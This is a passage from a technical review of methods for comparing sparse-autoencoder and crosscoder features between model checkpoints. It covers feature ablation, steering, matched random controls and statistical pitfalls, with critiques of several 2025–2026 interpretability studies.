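For $q=0.2$ and $n=100$, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval around an observed difference of zero would run from about −9 to +9 points, and the experiment would detect a true difference of 12 points only 80% of the time. It could rule out that the exclusive features account for most of a large gain in accuracy, but not that they account for 5 points of it. Detecting a difference of 3 points 80% of the time would take about 1,700 problems. A graded outcome, such as the probability of the correct answer, might need fewer.

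A null result also needs evidence that the ablation could have changed the score. If removing features known to matter for arithmetic also left the score unchanged, the test would be too weak to support any conclusion about the exclusive features. The effect of fine-tuning may also lie outside the exclusive features, in shared features that now fire more strongly or in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. When Minder and colleagues compared base and chat models over full responses, the reconstruction error accounted for slightly more of the difference than all the features together. The evidence therefore supports nothing stronger than the title's wording, "not detectably task-causal", but it does show that a high specificity score and recurrence across seeds don't establish a causal role.

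### Pairing and reporting

The controls imply that the most important rule in collecting the data is that each pair of activation vectors must come from the same token in the same context. This rule is easy to break with reinforcement learning, because a researcher may want to study each checkpoint on its own answers. The safe procedure is to collect answers from both checkpoints and run every answer through both. Using a chat template for only one checkpoint also breaks the pairing, because it changes the context of every later token.

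Even perfectly paired tokens can give misleading results if one model has hardly been trained on them. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the template tokens that mark turns in a conversation. These features may be real, but a researcher should report how many exclusive features remain without those tokens.

The number of exclusive features means little without the counts from the controls, and the same filters have to be applied to the comparison and the controls. For example, a comparison might find 120 features exclusive to B, of which 60 pass latent scaling. If the matched-noise control finds 30 exclusive features, of which 6 pass, about a quarter of the 120 could be false, but only about a tenth of the 60. As with the other nulls, every run must use the same recipe. Each control needs several seeds, because a count of 6 from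 one crosscoder could easily have been 2 or 12.

### From two checkpoints to many

Crosscoders that cover a whole training run, like those of Ge and colleagues, are subject to both artefacts under an L1 penalty. Shrinkage makes a feature appear to emerge later than it does. If the true strength of a feature grows from 0.1 to 1.0 in equal steps over ten checkpoints and $\lambda$ is again 0.8, its decoder norm is zero at the first four checkpoints and only 0.1 at the fifth. Latent scaling can recover the true growth if the researcher computes $\beta^\varepsilon$ at every checkpoint, always using the feature's direction at the last checkpoint, and divides each result by the value at the last checkpoint. In this example the ratios are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. If the feature changes direction during training, the researcher needs to use its own direction at each checkpoint. Where the decoder norm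 is zero, the crosscoder doesn't provide a direction, so the researcher has to fit one to the reconstruction error.

Decoupling can split one feature into several that each cover a different stretch of training. The L1 penalty adds the norms over all checkpoints, so a single feature that covers 30 checkpoints incurs the same penalty as three features that fire on the same tokens and cover ten each. This may be why Ge and colleagues found three features for repeated text that took over from one another. To find such cases, a researcher can look for features whose activation strengths correlate closely but whose norms are large at different checkpoints.

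A separate control for every pair of checkpoints is impractical, since 32 checkpoints form 496 pairs. A single control can instead use 32 copies of one checkpoint, with noise that accumulates from copy to copy. Each addition of noise is matched to the real difference between neighbouring checkpoints. Neighbouring copies then resemble each other more than distant ones do, as in real training. The number of features that seem to appear or vanish at each copy gives a null count for the corresponding checkpoint. The control fails where the activations change so much that the noise would overwhelm the original vectors, as it might around step 1,000 in Pythia. For that period, it is better to use crosscoders that each cover fewer, closely spaced checkpoints and have their own control.

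## Removing the matched feature at both checkpoints

A feature can recur across seeds and pass every null while the model makes no use of it. Ablating a feature and its match, each at its own checkpoint, tests whether the two do the same job:

1. Run the same text through checkpoints A and B. Keep each model's activation vectors at the chosen layer and its next-token probabilities.
2. Compute the feature's strength on every token at A with A's dictionary, and its match's strength at B with B's dictionary.
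3. At each checkpoint, subtract the strength times the decoder direction from every activation vector, and run the later layers on the result.
4. Subtract the original output from the new one. The difference is the effect of the removal.
5. Compare the two effects on the same tokens.
6. Repeat the test with control features, and with the feature's match in a second dictionary trained on A.

In step 3, the researcher should subtract the matched feature's contribution from the original vector and leave the rest unchanged, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction instead would add an error that can be much larger than the effect of one feature.

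The code may also fail to remove what it should, so this is worth checking. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited a program for switching off single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The program zeroed values after the layer had mixed the heads' outputs, so its estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones.

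### How often a match has the same effect

Before comparing checkpoints, a researcher needs to know how often the test fails when the model is the same. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders (networks that turn an image into one vector per patch). Like the causal similarity of Suvorikova and colleagues, Li's measure compares the changes in the output that come from removing each feature. With $\delta_i$ for the change from removing feature $i$, the output error of its match $\pi(i)$ is

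$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta_{\pi(i)}-\delta_i\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the difference between the effects can be at most half the size of the first effect. A match whose removal has the same effect at half the size scores exactly 0.25.

Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and tested every feature against its one-to-one match in each of the other four. That gave 2,560 pairs per setting. In the table, a match is strong if the cosine exceeds 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder weights.

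| Setting | Features | Active per token | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Only strong matches passed, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6. The pass rates were almost the same on 500 new images. At layer 6, the pass rate was 7.5% with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5, so the bound matters less than the setting. Because the settings differ in several ways, the table can't show whether the layer or the number of active features explains the gap between them.

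Pairs almost never passed by accident. When Li permuted the matches among the sampled features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. With their own matches, the same features passed in 54 to 356 of 512 pairs, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and only one of 5,120 passed when the SAEs were trained on Gaussian surrogate data. Permuted matches are an easy null to beat, but a pass is still good evidence that a match isn't accidental.

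A failure is much weaker evidence than a pass, because between 30% and 88% of matched pairs failed even though the model was identical. Splitting explains few of these failures. When Li replaced the match with the best weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. All the SAEs in a setting trained on the same 4,000 images, so different training data could lower the pass rates further.

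The pass rate between checkpoints therefore needs the same correction as the match rate, with the pass rate between two dictionaries of A as the baseline.

### Agreement at the layer itself

Li also compared what the two features add to the activation vectors, before any later layer runs. Because decoder directions have length 1, the error at this layer depends on three numbers:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

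Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, and $\rho$ is the activation similarity defined by Suvorikova and colleagues, which Li calls the code cosine. The ratio $r$ is the norm of the match's strengths divided by the norm of the first feature's strengths.

A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.95, a code cosine of 0.90 and equal norms has a layer error of $2-2\times0.95\times0.90=0.29$. This fails the bound of 0.25, although either cosine alone would look like an excellent match. The pair would fail at any other norm ratio too, because the error is lowest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$, or 0.27 here. A pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.866, so even features with identical strengths need directions within 30 degrees of each other. At the common cut-off of 0.7, the lowest possible error is 0.51.

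The layer error predicted the result of the output test well. A rule that applied the bound of 0.25 to the layer error mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it remained more accurate than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. It was also much faster than the output test, adding 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2 layer 6 compared with about 1.1 seconds.

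One wrong prediction persisted on a third set of images. The pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, so the later layers turned a modest difference into a large one. Such cases were rare because both removals passed through the same later layers. When the removals are made at different checkpoints, the later layers differ too. A small layer error then shows that the two features add nearly the same thing to the activation vectors, but not that the later layers still process it in the same way.

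### When the later layers differ

The output comparison also needs to change. Li could subtract one effect from the other because both were vectors in the output space of a single encoder. Two distant checkpoints may use different coordinates even in their last layer, but they share a vocabulary. With language models, the researcher can therefore define $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ as the changes in the log-probability of every possible next token. Weighting each token by its average probability under the two models keeps thousands of very unlikely tokens from dominating the comparison.

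Li's measure also mixes the kind of effect with its size. If $C$ is the cosine between the two effects and $R$ is the size of the effect at B divided by its size at A, then

$$\epsilon=1+R^2-2RC$$

Suppose the effects have a cosine of 0.98 and the one at B is 1.8 times as large. The error is 0.71 when measured from A to B, which clearly fails, but only 0.22 when measured from B to A, which passes because the ratio is then $1/1.8$. The feature's effect has nearly the same direction at both checkpoints but is larger at B. A single pass or fail would hide this, so it is better to report $C$ and $R$ separately.

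A single number such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, can also hide a change in the feature's effect. Removing the feature might produce a divergence of 0.1 at both checkpoints but affect predictions of verbs at one and place names at the other.

### Four cells instead of two

Even a clear difference between $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ could mean that the feature changed, that the rest of the model changed, or that the match is wrong. To tell these apart, a researcher can remove each checkpoint's feature from each checkpoint's model. Removing A's feature from model B means applying A's encoder to B's activation vectors, subtracting A's decoder direction scaled by the resulting strengths, and running B's later layers. With a crosscoder, both versions of the feature share one strength, so only the direction changes.

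No published study seems to have tried this design for matched features, so the interpretations below are based on reasoning. The numbers are invented examples of how much the log-probability of the correct next token falls when the feature is removed.

| A's feature in A | A's feature in B | B's feature in A | B's feature in B | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | Same feature, same use |
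| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.11 | Same feature, but model B relies on it less |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.41 | Similar importance, in a new direction |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.06 | Wrong or poor match; model B still uses A's feature |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Model B lost the feature, or both dictionaries miss it there |

The design helps most when the match is poor. Removing A's feature has an effect of 0.40 in A and 0.38 in B, so the model kept the feature and the second dictionary failed to describe it. If we removed only A's feature in A and B's feature in B, the effects would be 0.40 and 0.06, and we might wrongly conclude that training had nearly eliminated the feature. Li's failure rates suggest that such cases will be common.

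If B relies on the feature less than A does, the researcher should check how much the ablation removed. The feature may fire more weakly on B's activation vectors, so the later layers may not have changed. To isolate the later layers, the researcher can run B's later layers on activation vectors from A, as Minder and colleagues did with a base model and its chat version. This works only if the checkpoints are similar enough that the hybrid model still predicts text about as well as the two originals.

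A feature's direction can also change just because the whole activation space rotated. Each checkpoint's direction will then work only in its own model. To check for this, the researcher can align the two spaces with a Procrustes fit and repeat the test. If all four effects then come out near 0.40, this suggests that only the coordinates changed. Features with effects of the same size can still do different things, so the researcher should also compare which tokens' probabilities changed.

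The pattern can be put into one number. With $E_{ij}$ for the effect of removing checkpoint $i$'s feature in model $j$, the interaction is

$$I=\tfrac12\,(E_{AA}+E_{BB}-E_{AB}-E_{BA})$$

This value is near zero when only the model's reliance or only the quality of the match differs. It is 0.36 for the new direction in the table and 0.17 for the lost feature, where the differences between the two features and between the two models are equally large. The researcher can check how much of this the refit could produce by replacing B's feature with its match in a second dictionary for A and computing the same quantities.

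### Relative indirect effects across pretraining

In the largest study of feature ablation across checkpoints, each model loses only its own version of the feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three language models with about a billion parameters each. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered the middle layer of two or three checkpoints. The task was subject–verb agreement. For instance, after "The granddaughters of every customer", the model should prefer the start of "don't" to the start of "doesn't".

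For a prompt $x$, their score $m$ and the indirect effect of a feature are

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

$$\mathrm{IE}=m(x\mid\text{feature removed})-m(x)$$

so a positive effect means that the feature helps the model choose the right verb. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_2|}{|\mathrm{IE}_1|+|\mathrm{IE}_2|}$$

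A value near 1 means the feature matters mainly at the later checkpoint, and a value near 0 means it matters mainly at the earlier one. With three checkpoints, each checkpoint's value is its share of the total.

In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion. The features that mattered early often responded to particular words or endings, such as "woman" or "-ists". Later ones responded to broader classes, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs. New features kept gaining importance after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, several early features worked in only one language, and by the end of training more of the ten most important features were shared by several languages. Hindi and Arabic each shared fewer of them, and most of the ones Hindi shared were punctuation features.

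Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients rather than ablating every feature. This method adds up how sensitive the score is to a feature as the feature's strength goes from zero to its actual value. They took ten steps along this path and obtained estimates for all features at once. They caution that gradient methods do not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

The estimate can differ from a real ablation when features are redundant. Suppose the score depends on whichever of two features is stronger, and both are equally strong. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there. But if both shrink together along the path, as they would when one set of passes covers all features, the method divides the whole effect between them. Each feature's estimate then differs from the effect of removing it alone, though it may be useful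 for finding backups.

In Pythia and OLMo, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each subtask, one at a time. RelIE's average rank correlation with the ratio of the real effects at two checkpoints was 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for the relative decoder norm. This is good evidence that RelIE ranks important features correctly, but it doesn't cover features with small effects.

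The ratio can be badly misleading when both effects are small. If removing a feature changes the score by 0.001 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.02 at the later one, RelIE is $0.02/0.021=0.95$. Effects of 0.1 and 2.0 give the same value, even though the second feature clearly gained importance and the first may never have mattered. Bayazit and colleagues guard against this by setting estimated effects below 0.1 to zero, but a cut-off can also create differences. If it applies to each checkpoint separately, effects of 0.09 and 0.11 become 0 and 0.11, and RelIE rises from 0.55 to 1. A researcher should report both effects, with their uncertainty, next to the ratio.

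The absolute values in the formula also hide reversals in a feature's effect. A feature that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and harms by 0.3 at the other scores 0.5 and looks shared. If every removal has twice the effect in the later model, every feature scores 0.67.

The crosscoder may account for part of the turnover. Bayazit and colleagues trained it with an L1 penalty, which can push a feature's decoder norm to zero at a checkpoint that has the feature. Removing the feature at that checkpoint then does nothing, so the feature appears to have no causal role. One Pythia feature for regular plural nouns had 99% of its effect at 4 billion tokens and 1% at the end of training. Since accuracy stayed high, the final model presumably still represented plural nouns, perhaps in another slot. The crosscoder also fitted the final checkpoint worst. Running the model on the crosscoder's reconstructions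 raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end. The broad move from words to grammatical classes is plausible and appeared in OLMo too, but when a single feature gained or lost its role is much less certain.

### Zero or mean ablation

The usual way to remove a feature is to set its strength to zero. The alternative, mean ablation, sets it to the feature's average strength over many tokens. Huang warns that zeroing an attention head produces activations that never occurred in training, so part of the damage may come from the unusual input. Huang did not run mean ablation to measure how large that part is.

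The concern is weaker for sparse features, because their strength is already zero on most tokens. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens with an average strength of 3 when active, its overall mean is 0.03, and the two methods remove almost the same amount. If it fired on 60% of tokens instead, the mean would be 1.8, and the two methods could give quite different results. Removing even a sparse feature can put the model in an unnatural state, for example when it processes text about Paris with its Paris feature switched off.

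Mean ablation has another problem when the feature's mean differs between checkpoints. If the mean rises from 1.8 at A to 2.4 at B, the ablation sets the feature to a different level at each. Setting it to zero at both is easier to interpret. For features active on a large share of tokens, it is safest to run both mean and zero ablation and check whether the conclusion holds.

### Which tokens to measure

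Many studies measure a feature's effect at the token where it fires most strongly. The dictionary determines which token that is, so two dictionaries can give different effects just because the researcher measured them at different tokens. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, with one change to the training recipe in each. Any two had the same top token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. Agreement fell further with more evaluation text, because there were more candidate tokens.

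Noël then calculated how much of the variance in measured effects came from disagreement between dictionaries about particular features. This share was 7.6% in the larger model and 11.9% in the smaller one when each dictionary used its own top tokens, and fell to 0.0% and 2.4% when all six used the same tokens. Another reasonable rule for choosing the common tokens gave 6.3% for the smaller model, so the size of the reduction depends somewhat on the rule. Variation between tokens for the same feature was far larger, at 67.4% of the total, so one token per feature is too few, whichever one the researcher picks.

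Comparing checkpoints also requires common tokens, but testing only on those can hide a real change. Noël kept only tokens where the feature fired in every dictionary, which left 55% of features in one model and 35% in the other. If a feature for legal contracts comes to fire on insurance policies too, a test on the contract tokens alone will miss its wider use. The researcher can divide the tokens into those where the feature fires at both checkpoints, only at A, and only at B. If removing the feature has similar effects on the common tokens at both checkpoints, and the feature also fires on many new tokens at B, that would mean it has the same function in more contexts.

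The amount removed also varies. In Noël's data, the median length of the subtracted vector was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most common tenth. Rare features in a trained dictionary had 0.68 times the effect of those in a partly random dictionary, but 1.69 times the effect when Noël divided each effect by this length. Activation vectors often grow during training, so a checkpoint study should report effects both as measured and per unit of length. It should also leave out the special token at the start of the text, whose unusually large activation vector can dominate an average.

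### When the early checkpoint is near chance

Removing a feature can't damage a skill that the model does not have yet. In Pythia after 128 million tokens, agreement accuracy was about 50%, so removing any feature could hardly lower it. If removal has an effect at a later checkpoint, that might be because the model has learned the skill, not because the feature has changed. The feature could have been present all along.

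A graded score can detect effects of removing a feature that accuracy misses. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 arithmetic questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where a loss of confidence might change no answers. In both cases, the log-probability of the correct answer could still change. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a study separate from SAE-Track, gives an example from the language model OLMoE. Removing one group of attention heads left accuracy unchanged, but the average gap between the raw output scores of the correct and wrong names shrank from 3.95 to 0.95.

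Log-probabilities do not remove the floor altogether. If the early model's log-probability for the correct verb is on average only 0.05 higher than for the incorrect one, removing a feature that accounts for the whole gap lowers it by 0.05. If the gap in the later model is 4.0 and the same feature accounts for a tenth of it, removing the feature lowers it by 0.4. The feature's effect grew eightfold while its share of the gap fell from 100% to 10%. Both figures are worth reporting, although the share becomes unstable when the gap is close to zero.

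The early checkpoint also needs a positive control, such as removing the 50 features with the largest effects together. If that changes nothing either, the researcher can look for effects on ordinary next-token prediction, where even an early model does better than chance.

### Backup features that hide an effect

A small effect may also mean that something else does the same job. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that respond to one word from several language models. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than removing random features of similar strength.

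The effect of the removal depended partly on the family of SAE. Cho and colleagues read a prediction directly from the edited layer and ranked the possible words. With LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, the word kept a similar rank (no worse than twice its original rank) for 96% to 98% of features. With the GemmaScope SAEs, the figure was 62% to 71% for Gemma 2 but 91% for Gemma 3 1B.

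Cho and colleagues call the LlamaScope features locally redundant. The redundancy could come from the dictionary as much as from the model. If one dictionary represents a word with a single feature and another divides it among three, removing one of the three will do little harm to the model's performance. A feature that splits between checkpoints would then seem to lose its function even though the model had not changed. The researcher should therefore use the same type of dictionary at both checkpoints, and should also remove each feature together with others that fire on the same tokens.

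Xu found a clear case of redundancy by removing two groups of attention heads in Pythia. Before the removal, Pythia completed sentences with the correct one of two names 90.4% of the time. Removing the first group alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the second alone lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 points, more than the 26 expected if the two effects simply added up, and the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. A researcher who removed only the first group would have concluded that it did nothing useful.

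For two features, or two groups, the size of the backup is

$$S=E_{12}-E_1-E_2$$

where $E_{12}$ is the damage from removing both. In Xu's example, $S$ is $53-33+7=27$ points. If a feature's own effect falls between checkpoints while $S$ rises, the model may have gained a second route to the same answer rather than stopped using the first.

### How many matched random controls

Removing anything from a model can do some damage, so an effect means little until the researcher compares it with matched random controls. These should change the model's activations by the same amount and on the same tokens. It helps to use two kinds of control, because each makes up for the other's weakness. Random directions are the easiest to match, but the model is insensitive to many of them. Other trained features with similar strength and firing rate are a harder test, but they usually fire on different tokens.

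Results from random controls can vary widely. For each comparison, Xu drew ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the heads being tested. For one task in Pythia, removing the tested heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, while removing the random sets lowered it by 21.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5. A single random set could therefore have made the tested heads look either decisive or unimportant. Xu attributes the spread to heads in the earliest layers, which process the input for every task.

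Ten controls are also too few to reach a p-value of 0.05. The minimum is 19, which still gives a very rough estimate. When the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 with 99 controls and about 0.007 with 999. Around 100 controls is reasonable for a feature chosen in advance, and 1,000 is better when the result is close to the threshold.

Huang used 1,000 random draws and limited the computation by measuring each of GPT-2's 144 heads once and then resampling those results. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Their average effect was 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads in the same layers, and no random draw had as large an effect ($p=0.001$). Separating selection from testing matters just as much when comparing checkpoints, because features chosen for the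 largest changes in effect are chosen partly because of noise, and those changes will shrink on new text.

Huang also tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. Neither the first run ($p=0.078$) nor a larger one ($p=0.274$) found a significant difference. The heads clearly mattered, but perhaps not for copying in particular. Showing that a feature gained a specific function during training requires the same kind of comparison with another task.

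To claim that a feature has changed, the researcher has to run the controls at both checkpoints. Suppose removing a feature lowers performance by 0.10 at checkpoint A and 0.30 at B, while removing the median control lowers it by 0.02 at A and 0.06 at B. The feature is five times as important as a typical control at both checkpoints, so the threefold growth in its effect reflects a model that has become more sensitive to any removal. If the controls had stayed at 0.02, the growth would be specific to the feature. The control features also need to be matched between checkpoints about as well as the feature under test. Poorly matched controls would change a great deal between dictionaries, which could make a real change in the tested feature look ordinary.

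## Steering with the matched feature at both checkpoints

Steering adds the feature's direction to the activation vectors at a chosen strength. It tests whether the later layers respond to that direction, even if the earlier layers never produce it. Ablation tests whether the model relies on the feature in a given text, so it has no effect where the feature doesn't fire. Using both helps show which layers changed. If training made the earlier layers produce a feature that the later layers could already use, the effect of ablation grows while the effect of steering stays the same.

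1. Choose prompts and token positions, and use the same ones at checkpoints A and B.
2. At each checkpoint, measure the typical length of the activation vectors and the feature's typical strength on tokens where it fires.
3. Add the feature's direction at several strengths, positive and negative, and record how the log-probability of each possible next token changes.
4. Repeat with control directions of the same length at the same tokens.
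5. Plot the effect against the strength for each checkpoint, together with the spread of the controls.

If the researcher measures only the words that the feature promotes most at A, the feature's effect will tend to look weaker at B. The comparison is fairer if the researcher chooses words from both checkpoints using half of the prompts and measures the effect on the other half.

### Matching the strength

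Steering at checkpoint $t$ replaces an activation vector $x$ with

$$x'=x+\alpha_t\,d^t$$

where $d^t$ has length 1. Most transformers rescale the activation vector before each later layer reads it, so what matters is mainly the size of $\alpha_t$ relative to the length of $x$. With $n_t$ for the median length of the activation vectors and $m_t$ for the feature's median strength when it fires, the researcher can set

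$$\alpha_t=s\,n_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad\alpha_t=c\,m_t$$

and keep $s$ or $c$ the same at both checkpoints.

Suppose the activation vectors have a typical length of 20 at A and 50 at B, and the feature's typical strength grows in proportion, from 4 to 10. The later layers respond identically at both checkpoints to a push of the same relative size:

| Push as a share of vector length | Strength at A | Strength at B | Rise in log-probability of the target word |
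|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 50 | 0.3 |

With a strength of 4 at both checkpoints, the effect is 1.0 at A and 0.4 at B, so the feature seems to have lost more than half of its influence. With a strength of 20, the effect is 0.3 at A and 1.7 at B, so its influence seems to have grown almost sixfold. The effect at A is small because the push is as long as the vector itself and disrupts the model. The feature has not changed, and either of the two scalings gives equal effects at both checkpoints.

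The two scalings give different results if the activation vectors grow but the feature doesn't. If the feature's typical strength had stayed at 4, a push of 10 at B would still have an effect of 1.0, but a push of 4 would have an effect of only 0.4. The later layers would be as sensitive as before, but the feature's ordinary influence would have fallen. A researcher should report the results from both scalings.

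Adding a fixed amount is also safer than two common alternatives. Setting the feature to a fixed strength raises it on tokens where it is weaker but lowers it where it is stronger. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition for this reason. Multiplying the existing strength does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, so at an early checkpoint where the feature never fires, the measured effect would be zero regardless of how the later layers would respond to the feature.

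### Response curves and controls

For a small push, the change in the model's outputs is approximately $\alpha Jd$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each output to each entry of the activation vector. Reversing the push should therefore reverse the effect. General damage to the model doesn't reverse in this way, so the researcher can reduce its influence by computing

$$E_{\text{odd}}(\alpha)=\tfrac12\big(E(\alpha)-E(-\alpha)\big)$$

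If adding the direction raises a word's log-probability by 0.9 and subtracting it lowers it by 0.3, this gives 0.6.

As with ablation, the controls should include random directions and unrelated trained features, and they have to run at both checkpoints. Trained features are easier to match to the feature being tested here than in ablation, because the researcher chooses which tokens to steer and how strongly.

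### Features that reinforcement learning strengthened

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) intervened on models both before and after training. They trained two Qwen base models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on 47,000 mathematics problems, each once with reinforcement learning (RL) and once with supervised fine-tuning. The RL models also improved on nearly all of the five multiple-choice tests outside mathematics.

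To find out why, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base, fine-tuned and RL models together. For each test, they took the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were stronger in the RL model. In the 4B model 50 features met their threshold on all five tests, and in the 7B model 16 did. They set these features to zero in the RL models and to 3.0 in the base models. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

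| Test | RL 4B, features off | RL 7B, features off | Base 4B, features at 3.0 | Base 7B, features at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
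| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

LogiQA and PIQA weren't used to choose the features, so the effects there can't come from selecting and testing on the same questions. But every figure covers only questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, so steering can only lower the RL models' scores from 100% and raise the base models' scores from 0%. Answering at random would raise a base model's score to 25% on a test with four options, 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five, and 50% on PIQA, which has two. Half of the 14 gains are no larger than random answering would produce. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are more persuasive, although many kinds of disturbance might lead the base model to correctly answer questions it had narrowly missed.

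Shi and colleagues don't report results for steering with random features at the same strength, for strengths other than 3.0, or for questions that the base model already answered correctly. They also disabled the features only in the RL models and amplified them only in the base models. Without also disabling them in the base models and amplifying them in the RL models, the study can't show whether training changed how the later layers respond. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the relevant upstream circuitry but doesn't activate it naturally. Steering bypasses the upstream layers, so it supports only the narrower claim that the later layers can respond to the features.

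The way Shi and colleagues chose the features may also have introduced a bias. The crosscoder's encoder sums contributions from all three models, but they computed each feature's strength from one model's contribution at a time. If the encoder gives the RL model's activations more weight, a feature that both models share equally will look stronger in the RL model. Running the same activations through both sets of encoder weights would measure this bias.

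Shi and colleagues also trained separate crosscoders for five checkpoints of each training run. The 50 features most specific to the tuned model overlapped heavily between checkpoints in supervised fine-tuning, but hardly at all in RL until near the end. They interpret this as continual reorganisation during RL. However, they describe no step for matching features between these crosscoders, even though they note that feature numbering may differ between them. Since few features were strongly specific to the RL models, the top 50 there could also be mostly noise from refitting the crosscoder.

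### A single feature for tool calls

Shportko and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with RL to call tools (external functions listed in the prompt). They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them with reserved exclusive slots, but used the full set only to test reconstruction. When they replaced the RL model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, the share of prompts on which the model named a listed tool rose for every crosscoder, from 19% to 50.1% on average. The same replacement in the base model raised the share from 0% to 6.8%.

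Surprisingly, an imperfect copy of the activations improves the model. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder discards irrelevant noise. Alternatively, the RL model may often be so close to calling a tool that many disturbances would make it do so. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error would help to distinguish these explanations.

The main steering result comes from one crosscoder at layer 13 of the RL model. Amplifying a single RL-exclusive feature to 32 times its existing strength raised the score by 65.0 points on 40 prompts, with a 95% interval of 47.9 to 82.1. In an ordinary crosscoder, steering one feature raised the score by 47.5 points, and steering 33 features raised it by 70.0. Multipliers between about 6 and 32 generally worked best, and a multiplier of 64 on 33 features did not improve the score. Steering a single feature raised the score by at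 least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested.

A gain of 65 points is possible only if the starting score was 35% or lower. Reconstruction with the same crosscoder, without any steering, raised the score from 19% to 57% on a set of 100 prompts. Reconstruction alone may therefore produce much of the gain.

The controls are inconclusive. Steering with features exclusive to the base model had no effect, but their direction in the RL model is zero by construction, so this only checks the code, as Shportko and colleagues acknowledge. Steering with fewer than ten shared features produced gains of up to 47.5 points, but these features were also chosen for responding to tool-related text. Shportko and colleagues report no steering with random directions of equal length, and they did not repeat the best setting on new prompts.

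The score also counts a call to any listed tool as correct. In one example, the request is unclear and the RL model responds with a clarifying question. With steering, its output instead contains a made-up request to split a list of numbers and a tool call to do it, which receives full marks. The feature responds to the formatting around tool calls. The experiment is good evidence that amplifying the feature makes the RL model write more tool calls, but not that the model chooses tools better. Shportko and colleagues likewise describe the effect as a change in propensity. They also write in their conference abstract that the features "causally mediate" tool calling, but without an ablation the steering result doesn't establish that the model normally depends on them. They didn't steer the base model with the feature, so the result doesn't show whether RL changed the response to it.

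### A response without use

Even a large and specific response doesn't prove that the model was using the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this problem, which it calls an interpretability illusion, for activation patching. That method replaces the component of an activation vector along one direction with its value from another input.

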